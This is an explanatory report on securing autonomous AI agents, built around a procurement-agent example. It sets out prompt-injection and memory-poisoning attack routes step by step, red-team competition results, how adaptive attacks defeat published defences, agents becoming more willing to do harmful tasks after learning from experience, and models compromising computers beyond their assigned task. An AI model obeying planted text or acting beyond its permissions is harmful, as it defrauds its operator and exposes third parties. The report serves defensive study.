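# Cybersecurity Resilience of Autonomous AI Agents in Connected Systems, and How to Govern It

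## AI agents, connected services and cyber resilience

An AI agent is a system, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can send the email, change the database record or make the payment itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes such a system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Static software has no such discretion. It follows its code and changes only when someone changes the code or the settings.

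The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and gives it its permissions. The model provider is the company that trains and supplies the model the agent uses. These are often different companies, and neither controls the other services and organisations that the agent deals with. Agents, online services, data sources, software registries and organisations form a connected ecosystem when they exchange messages, code or permissions. An agent that goes wrong in such an ecosystem can do harm well beyond its operator.

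A company might use an agent to handle its purchasing. The agent reads email from suppliers, queries the company's finance system, exchanges messages with the suppliers' own agents and approves payments. This example is adapted from guidance that ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, published in May 2026 with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The suppliers' agents are added here to include other organisations' software. In the agencies' hypothetical scenario, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. These actions appear in the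 logs as the work of a trusted agent, so the company detects the attack late. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so under their guidance the company should not have built this agent.

### The parts of an agent

At the centre is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that takes text in and puts text out. On its own it cannot query a finance system or remember last week's invoice. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use the word "harness" for the software that supplies what the model lacks (other writers say "scaffold"). They divide its work into eight functions:

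- planning the task and deciding when to stop
- choosing what information the model receives and what the agent retains
- turning the model's output into actions through tools
- supplying standing instructions
- sandboxing, which fixes what the agent's processes can technically reach
- permissions, which settle what the agent may do without asking
- checking results and keeping records
- handling retries, timeouts and saved progress

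Sandboxing and permissions are similar, but one can fail while the other works. Even if a perfect sandbox limits the procurement agent to email and the finance system, the agent could still approve a payment without authority.

An agent's harness can strongly affect both its performance and its safety. Gertler and colleagues report that the same model completed 12% of tasks in one harness and 2% in another on a test of mobile software tasks. They also cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how readily its models compromised computers outside the limits of an assigned task. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the harness and instructions of a deployed product. This figure comes from one evaluation and can't be applied generally. Still, a safety test of the same model in a different harness gives an operator only limited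 information about its own agent.

Tools are the programs and services that the agent can call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. An agent would use a retrieval tool to look up a purchase order and an execution tool to approve a payment. Many agents also use skills, which are written descriptions of how to reach a goal. The same skill can lead to different tool calls, although people often take it for a fixed procedure. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model still selects the tools at run time.

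Agent memory is information that the agent stores and reads again in later tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term more broadly and lists four kinds: the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a store that persists across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. For security, the most important distinction is between memory that disappears when the task ends and memory that remains. The procurement agent's persistent memory might hold suppliers' bank details and notes on which suppliers tend to invoice late. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, memory consists of ordinary text files.

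Finally, an agent holds credentials, which are secrets, such as passwords, keys or tokens, that prove to a service who is calling. The procurement agent has one for the mailbox and another for the finance system. The finance system checks the token but cannot check why the request was made, so anyone who steals the token or steers the agent can act with the agent's rights.

### One invoice, step by step

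Pirch and colleagues trace how a task passes through agents of the OpenClaw type, open-source systems that people run on their own machines and extend with third-party skills. Their example is a weather report. With an invoice for €4,200 it goes like this:

1. The supplier's email arrives at the gateway, the component that controls who may contact the agent. The sender is on the company's list, so the gateway lets it through.
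2. The harness assembles a text for the model from the agent's standing instructions, relevant memory (this supplier's past orders), descriptions of the available tools and skills, and the recent session. It adds the email.
3. The model outputs a structured request to look up the purchase order. The harness attaches the credential, runs the query and appends the result to the same text.
4. The model receives the longer text and outputs another request, this time to ask the supplier's agent whether the goods have shipped. The reply joins the text as well.
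5. The model requests approval of the payment. The harness checks whether the agent may approve €4,200 without a person. It may, and the finance system pays.
6. The model signals that it has finished, or the agent reaches its maximum number of steps. The harness sends a confirmation, and the agent saves a note that this supplier's invoice matched its order.

Pirch and colleagues also write the loop as an algorithm, and two of its lines, put into words, carry most of what follows:

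*system prompt = f(identity, memory, tools, skills, session context)*

*next output = model(message list)*

The message list starts with the system prompt and the email, and every output and tool result is added to it. The model therefore receives the company's instructions, the finance record and whatever the supplier wrote as one body of text. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, trusted and untrusted material shared this context. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them.

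### Vulnerabilities and patches in static software

The finance system that the agent queries is static software, and the older vocabulary of cybersecurity fits it well. The most common definition of *vulnerability* in NIST's glossary is a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Suppose the finance system's login page skips the password check whenever a request is malformed in a certain way. A programmer can find the faulty line of code that causes this.

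A patch is a change to software that corrects a vulnerability. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, single out patching among the possible responses. An organisation can put a firewall in front of a flawed login page, switch the page off or buy insurance, but only a patch, an update or an upgrade to a sound version can remove the vulnerability completely while keeping every function. Patches can come late, or never if the vendor has stopped supporting the product. Even so, defenders of static software usually know what a complete repair would look like.

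The attack surface is every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the finance system, those points are its login page, its network connections and its administrators' accounts. The owner can list these points and reduce their number, for instance by running less code.

Agents inherit all of this, because most of an agent is ordinary software. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 OpenClaw flaws added to the public CVE list between its release in November 2025 and May 2026, five of them critical. Programmers can patch such flaws in the usual way. But an agent's attack surface also includes the content it reads. Kim and colleagues compare a simple chatbot, where the only route for an attack runs from the user's input to the model's output, with a system of several agents, where an attacker can target the models, the shared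 memory, the tools or the outside environment. Any supplier who can email the procurement agent could try to attack it that way, and the company cannot close the mailbox because the agent needs it to do its job.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Writers often call agents adaptive but mean different things by it. Kim and colleagues mean that an agent can choose its workflow based on the task and the input. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, mean that it updates its behaviour through memory, feedback and reinforcement signals. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, also ask how oversight duties change once somebody updates or reconfigures an agent. It helps to distinguish variation with context, change through memory and change through model replacement.

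An agent's behaviour can vary with context even when the agent itself has not changed. If two invoices arrive for the same sum and one email mentions a disputed delivery, the agent may pay one and refer the other to a person. In the loop described above, the model is the same but the message list differs. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that even prompts that look identical can lead to different actions, partly because model output involves an element of chance. Static software can also treat two invoices differently, for example by holding every payment above €10,000, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote and an auditor can read.

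An agent's memory can gradually change its behavior. For example, after twenty matching invoices, an agent's notes might describe a supplier as dependable, and on the twenty-first the agent might skip the purchase-order check, even though nobody has changed the model or the settings. Pirch and colleagues focus on the point when an agent condenses its memory to save space, because an error or a planted sentence can remain in the shortened version and influence later tasks.

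Model replacement changes the function itself. It happens when the provider retires a model and puts a newer one behind the same service, or when the operator switches providers. The instructions and memory files stay the same, but a different model processes them.

Operators also change the harness, much as they would change static software. Gertler and colleagues note that some coding agents now write parts of their own harness. When such an edit lasts, it affects the agent in the same way memory does, because the agent's past output shapes its future behaviour.

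The distinction matters when anyone vouches for an agent. Suppose the company tests its procurement agent on 500 invoices in January and is satisfied with the results. Because the agent's behaviour varies with context, the results are good evidence only for invoices similar to those 500. The agent also has memory, so the results reflect the notes it had in January. If the provider replaces the model in March, the company is no longer running the system it tested.

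### Cyber resilience and its neighbours

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021), Volume 2 of NIST Special Publication 800-160, defines cyber resiliency (used here interchangeably with resilience) as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" attacks, break-ins and other harmful conditions that affect any system relying on networked computing. Here, "adapt" means that defenders and designers adjust a system to new threats. An agent does not become more resilient just because its behaviour drifts as its memory changes.

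The distinctive assumption behind cyber resilience, according to Ross and colleagues, is that a capable adversary will get past the defences and stay inside for a long time, perhaps unnoticed. The aim is then to keep the essential work going, if necessary by sacrificing less important parts of the system. Cyber resilience is closely related to four other properties.

| Property | Meaning | In the procurement example |
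|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | The ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and failures | An attacker gains control of the agent. Staff withdraw its payment rights, pay urgent suppliers by hand, restore a clean copy of its memory and tighten the approval rules. |
| Security | Freedom from conditions that can cause unacceptable loss of assets | An outsider cannot make the agent pay a false invoice or reveal a rival's prices. |
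| Robustness | Correct operation despite unusual or hostile input | The agent extracts the right amount from a crooked scan with a decimal comma. |
| Reliability | The ability to function under stated conditions for a stated period | The agent handles ordinary invoices correctly on every working day of the quarter. |
| Safety | Freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment | The agent does not order a cheaper valve that bursts under pressure. |

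This section follows Ross and colleagues' definitions of security, reliability and safety. Robustness has a looser meaning. NIST uses it for a model's resistance to prompt injection, while engineers commonly use it for resistance to any input or fault outside the normal range.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. An agent that processes ordinary invoices without error for a year is reliable, but one cleverly worded email may still compromise it. The properties can also conflict. After a break-in, the most secure step might be to cancel every credential the agent holds, but if the agent also pays the contractor who services the boilers, that step reduces safety. Ross and colleagues accept that a system may have to run temporarily in an unsafe or insecure state to keep operating or to recover, depending on its owners' priorities.

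Ross and colleagues count accidents and faults as adversity, as well as attacks, so their definition covers an agent that pays the wrong supplier with no attacker involved. NIST's list of agent risks likewise includes models that nobody has tampered with but that may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. However, Ross and colleagues' work does not fit agents perfectly, because they focus most of their analysis on skilled and persistent human intruders and wrote before agents of this kind were in use.

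### Three levels of rules

Agents are governed at three levels. The level closest to the agent is the operator's own rules, which set who may give the agent a new tool, how large a payment must be before a person has to approve it, and who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. The operator can change these rules quickly, but they don't bind anyone outside the company.

Bodies such as NIST publish technical standards and guidelines, which let many organisations work to the same description of good practice. These are often voluntary; private organisations, for example, need not follow Ross and colleagues' publication unless a contract or statute requires it. Some standards are shared formats, such as the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which agents connect to tools.

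Laws bind operators whether or not they agree to them. Jenkins and colleagues list the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation and the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, among the European Union laws that can apply to agents. They worry less that laws are missing than that existing ones fit agents poorly. For instance, the AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but one payment by the procurement agent may involve a model from one company, a harness from a second, a tool from a third and a message from a supplier's agent that none of them controls.

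There is disagreement about how far existing rules can apply to AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the comments that NIST received and, in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported widespread agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but will need adapting.

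## Prompt injection and the limits of patching

Prompt injection is the main reason for thinking that agents differ from static software in kind. The argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary code can keep instructions apart from data.
2. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.
3. Anyone who controls part of that text can therefore influence what the agent does.
4. Programmers cannot stop this by correcting a line of code, because no particular line is at fault.

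If all four hold, the usual cycle of finding a flaw and patching it does not carry over to the model inside an agent.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older problem. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the finance system has a search box for supplier names, and its programmer built each query by pasting the user's text into a line of SQL. A user who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may then be able to read or alter every supplier's record.

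The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the name. The database engine receives the name separately and treats it only as a value. Nothing a user types into the box can then run as a command, and the search works as before.

SQL injection can be completely fixed in static software, but many owners went years without applying the fix. The flaw is nearly thirty years old. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010, and websites became safer only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults.

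The second premise describes how language models work. A model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the earlier ones. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. That sentence enters the same sequence of tokens as the recruiter's request. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes text that it will later process. In a direct attack, the attacker types to the agent.

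Developers can make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction by marking untrusted text or training the model to prioritise the operator's instructions. Neither measure gives the model a separate channel for data, as a parameterised query does for a database. An attacker's text can still influence the agent to varying degrees (the third premise), and researchers have to measure how much.

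On the fourth premise, David C borrows the older idea of a confused deputy, a program whose caller tricks it into using rights that the caller lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

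The article states in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated" and elsewhere that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate it as fully as SQL injection. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because the argument is about current models and nobody has shown that a future design could not enforce a boundary. The weaker claim also leaves two remedies open. Developers might train models until planted text almost never works, or write ordinary code around the model that limits what a successful injection can achieve.

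### How often attacks succeed

The largest test so far of how well agents resist determined attackers ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the test, a public competition with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, with simulated tools and explicit rules for the agent to follow. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

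Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or roughly 3.4% of the time. They got every model to break its rules on every kind of behaviour they targeted. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. When indirect attacks aimed at actions the rules prohibited, they succeeded in 36.8% of sessions. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so part of the gap between direct and indirect attacks may reflect where the skilled participants spent their time. Still, the indirect figures are the relevant ones for an agent that reads suppliers' email.

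A second competition focused on indirect attacks and defined success more strictly. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give its user a final answer that showed no trace of it. Across 13 models, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models tended to be harder to attack, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

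A company cannot use these rates to predict how often its own agent will fail. The participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas real attackers usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. A real attacker might also send a second message after seeing the reply, which the competition did not test.

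Added defences have mostly done worse than their inventors reported. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences and attacked each one with methods adapted to it. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The twelve fall into four groups:

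- **Extra instructions.** One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%.
- **Extra training.** A model trained to resist injection went from 2% on the standard list to 96%.
- **Detectors.** These are separate programs that classify text as safe or unsafe. Three of the four failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Combining them did not solve the problem.
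- **Hidden checks.** One defence runs the model a second time on a different task and compares the tool calls. It failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

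Unlike the percentages from the competitions, these show how often a persistent attacker with ample computing power eventually succeeded. In the tests of detectors, the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score. A few of the twelve defences were meant for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Even so, operators can't rely on the original near-zero figures, because they need to know what happens when someone tries hard. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

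Training has improved a good deal since then. Developers publish some test results in reports called system cards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's figures, gives the success rates for attacks on models operating a web browser. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 80.41% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.68% of the time (1 in 148) against Claude Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rates fell to 7.43% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Mythos Preview.

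The gains have been uneven across models. Attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31% of tests before safeguards were applied, according to VentureBeat's report on the May 2026 system card. For its successor, Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published that July, which reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the card reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

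Zero successes out of 129 is a strong result, but it does not establish that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers also look for whatever the test left out, rather than sampling at random.

A model's resistance to injection also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes a smaller gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 1.000 for robustness on connectors (ready-made links to other services) and 0.910 on function calling, a more general way to give a model tools. Operators therefore need figures for the kind of agent they run, but often can't get them.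 In VentureBeat's comparison of four developers' documents, Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, OpenAI in one, and Google in none for Gemini. Meta had no system card for a closed model but offered a public set of test tasks.

### From one message to a thousand

A low success rate per message can still mean a high risk over time. Let *p* be the probability that one hostile message succeeds and *n* the number of hostile messages. The probability that a single message fails is 1 − *p*. If the messages are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

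*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each hostile message has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after roughly 693 messages. Cutting the success rate to 0.01% lets the agent receive about ten times as many hostile messages at the same overall risk. This is a worthwhile improvement, but an attacker who can automate the sending may be able to send ten times as many messages with little extra effort.

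Here *n* counts only hostile messages. A small company might take many years to receive 1,000 of them, while an agent that reads public web pages could encounter that many much sooner.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. In two published sets of results, the risk grows more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, and VentureBeat gives a similar series for Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards.

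| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

A likely explanation is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that each hostile message has a 1% chance of success on one task in ten, and no chance on the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.1%. An attacker who picks one task at random and sends 1,000 messages will almost certainly succeed if the task is the weak one and will fail otherwise, so the overall chance of success is about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if all tasks were equally weak. Unequal rates always lower the overall chance in this way, because 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ rises steeply at low values of *p* and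 then flattens out. The competition data fit this explanation, since Dziemian and colleagues found successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, after some 12,000 attempts.

Other kinds of dependence make matters worse. Attackers learn from failure, so the thousandth message may be much better than the first, and a *p* measured on a fixed list of attacks will then be too low. Attacks also transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks from their benchmark that had worked on Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. A company that has a second model check the first can't multiply the two failure rates, since a message that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. For the same reason, many operators could have few incidents for a year and then all be compromised in the same week.

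The formula is best used as a warning about small percentages. It should not be used to forecast when a particular agent will fail.

### Separating the plan from the data

The fourth premise is about the model, and an agent also contains ordinary code. Several research groups have tried to use that code to restore the boundary that the model lacks. The best-known design is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design with formal checks on plans, explains how it divides the work. Applied to the procurement agent, it would go roughly like this:

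1. A first model receives only the company's own request. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch the invoice, extract the amount, compare it with the purchase order, and pay if the two match.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from the supplier's email, a second model extracts it. That model cannot send instructions back to the first.
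4. The interpreter stores each extracted value with a label recording where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

A sentence hidden in the email can still make the second model extract the wrong amount, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The labels guard against many of the remaining attacks. For example, the company could forbid payments to any bank account whose number came from an email. The policy check would then block the payment if an injection changed the account number, even though the injection had deceived the model.

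Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, while an undefended agent completed 84%, a loss of about one task in twelve. The loss could be larger in jobs where the next step depends on the content of a message. If a supplier writes that the goods will come in two deliveries and asks for two payments, the first model's plan may not cover this, because the model wrote it before anyone opened the email.

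Somebody also has to write the policies, and the guarantees are only as reliable as the code that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a study of the design for company use, notes that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove where information can flow. It still recommends CaMeL, in addition to other defences, to companies that cannot retrain a model. If a supplier overstates the amount on an invoice without using an injection, only the comparison with the purchase order will catch it.

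CaMeL shows that the four-step argument supports a weaker conclusion than its wording suggests. Programmers can't patch the model, but they can write code that makes certain harmful actions impossible whatever the model outputs. David C recommends this kind of design and quotes a simpler rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose material it processes. This is a version of least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Applied strictly, the simpler rule would prevent the procurement agent from doing most of its job, because it couldn't pay anyone after reading a supplier's email.

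### People can be deceived too

Like an AI agent, a purchasing clerk receives real instructions and false ones through the same channel. Fraudsters persuade clerks to pay false invoices, and no fix can make clerks immune to this. Companies manage the risk by limiting what one person can approve and having a second person check large payments. On this view, agents pose an old problem in a new setting, and anyone willing to employ a clerk has no reason to refuse an agent.

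The objection is right that being open to deception doesn't make a worker unusable. It leaves the contrast with static software standing, however, because the clerk was never static software. It also passes over some differences between clerks and agents. An attacker can rehearse against a publicly available model as often as necessary without alerting the target. A clerk who has seen nine strange emails will probably be wary of the tenth, while an agent that keeps no memory of the nine will process the tenth as if it were the first. (An agent that does keep a memory has another weakness, since an attacker may be able to plant text there.)

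Most importantly, the same message can work on many agents at once, whereas a con artist who reuses a script still has to find a susceptible person each time. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already pointed out the risk of correlated failures across different AI systems.

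Copying also helps the defender, because when a developer trains a more resistant model, every operator that switches to it benefits. The drop from 80.41% to 0.68% in Anthropic's browser tests is far larger than one would expect from a fraud-awareness course for staff. None of these studies tested human clerks in the same scenarios, so they don't show whether an agent is easier to deceive than the person it replaces.

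### Patches fail as well

The contrast with static software also looks weaker in practice, because a patch may come late or never, and one that does arrive can break the service it is supposed to protect.

A run of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this danger. On 11 November, an outage interrupted Microsoft's email and workplace tools around the world. Disruptions followed at the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching.

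AI is indirectly involved because AI tools are finding more flaws in existing software, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers can use them. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicole Perlroth, who said that new vulnerabilities were being discovered at three times the previous year's pace. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that rushing fixes under this pressure raises the risk of downtime.

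The evidence is much better for the NSA case than for the others. McAfee also cites a newspaper report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix gaps found by AI. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

These failures make the two kinds of system less different in practice. An organisation that knows of a flaw in its finance system but will not risk installing the patch until the weekend is in much the same position until then as the operator of an agent. Both have to limit what an attacker could do with a known weakness that they cannot remove.

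The finance system's owner can fix the flaw, though. Once the corrected query is working, that search box is safe from SQL injection whatever anyone types, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the code. Retraining a model changes the odds that an injection will succeed across a vast range of possible messages, and the operator can check only a sample of them.

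## Change after deployment: memory, new skills and model updates

When a company approves an agent, it approves it in one particular state. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, write the state of an agent at step *t* as

*Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)*

*Θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. *M* is memory, *T* is the agent's tools and skills, and *W* is its workflow, including how it passes work to other agents. The company that tested its procurement agent in January approved *A₀*. By June, new memories, new skills or a newer model may have changed the agent, sometimes without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

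### A false supplier record

Suppose an attacker takes over the mailbox of one of the company's suppliers. On day 1 the attacker sends a new price list from that address. Near the end of the list, the attacker asks the company to note that the supplier has changed banks, that future payments should go to a new account, and that invoices will show the old account until the summer. No payment is due, so no payment check runs. When the task ends, the harness condenses the session into a few notes for the agent's memory. One note includes the supplier's new account number but not that it came from an email.

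In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information or instructions into an agent's memory so that they influence later tasks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes two earlier demonstrations. In AgentPoison, a planted memory hijacked an agent's actions. MINJA tricked agents into carrying out a malicious plan and then saving it. In more recent experiments, the attacker has no access to the memory and only writes something that the agent will read.

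*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden in ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, could make six models save a false memory. When the model controlled its own memory and the false memory concerned what the agent should do later, GPT-5.4 saved it in 97% of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%, and the other four models in 67% to 92%.

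For the next five weeks the agent handles other suppliers' invoices. The note is unlikely to affect this work, so anyone watching the agent would probably see nothing odd. Pulipaka and colleagues started new conversations without the original document and found that a memory manager retrieved the planted entry for 94% to 98% of related tasks, but for only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones.

On day 38 a genuine invoice for €4,200 arrives from the supplier. It matches the purchase order, and the goods have come. The harness searches the agent's memory for the supplier's name, finds the note and adds it to the model's input. The invoice shows the old account, as predicted in the note. The model requests a payment to the new account. The sum is within the agent's limit, so the finance system sends the money to the attacker.

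A detector that scans incoming email would find nothing wrong on day 38, because the invoice is genuine. The CaMeL-style rule that forbids payments to account numbers taken from emails would work only if the memory had kept the label showing the number's source. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve stored entries without checking their origin. In its tests on two agents, memory-poisoning attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average.

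When a planted memory surfaced in a related task, the agents that Pulipaka and colleagues tested acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Because an attack can also fail before that point, the overall success rate was lower, at 3% to 66% of related agent tasks.

After the payment, the agent saves a second note saying that it paid this supplier at the new account without problems. Deleting the original note would now leave the second one, which supports the same false account number. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, saw planted material spread to new entries in all five memory systems they tested. They joined office tasks into long sequences and planted one instruction in the first task of each. The agent later did what the attacker wanted at least once in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system, and in 30% to 71% after another model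 had refined the wording of the attack.

Those agents started with empty memories. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted instruction came up less often because the memory held much more material. In one memory system, it then had no later effect. In the worst-affected system, the agent followed the instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences included at least one such task. An agent with months of notes may therefore be harder to poison than one with an empty memory. A supplier record is still a good place for an attacker to plant an instruction, because every invoice from that supplier gives the agent a reason to retrieve the record.

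The company could have blocked this particular route cheaply by keeping bank details in the finance system instead of in agent memory. A person can then approve every change after phoning the supplier on a known number.

### Learning from experience

Memory can make an agent less safe even without an attack. Researchers call this behavioural drift, or "misevolution" when the agent's own learning causes it.

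Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect lessons from harmless web and household tasks, then gave the agents harmful requests. The model weights stayed the same, but the agent received the three most relevant lessons at each step. All seven models became more likely to carry out harmful requests. To rule out longer prompts as the cause, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o completed 37% of harmful browser tasks without lessons, 51% with them, and 38% with the extra instructions.

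The likely reason is that the lessons were all about how to complete tasks. A procurement agent with notes on 200 paid invoices, for example, has 200 examples of paying and perhaps none of refusing. Some of the increase occurred because the lessons also helped agents format their output correctly, so they finished harmful tasks that they would otherwise have failed. This accounted for up to 39% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues examined in the household tests and up to 17% in the browser tests. Adding lessons from refused tasks made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

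In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent condense its experience from three rounds of programming tasks into strategies. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another agent they tested, which retrained its own weights on tasks it had previously failed, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives the change in that agent's unsafe completions, shown in the last row below.

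| What changed | Agent | Harmful outcomes before | Harmful outcomes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons from harmless tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Browser agent using GPT-4o | 37% | 51% |
| Lessons from harmless tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Browser agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% |
| Strategies from programming tasks (Shao and colleagues) | Coding agent using Qwen3-Coder | 0.6% | 20.6% |
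| Retrained weights (*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*) | Computer-use agent | 39.5% | 55.3% |

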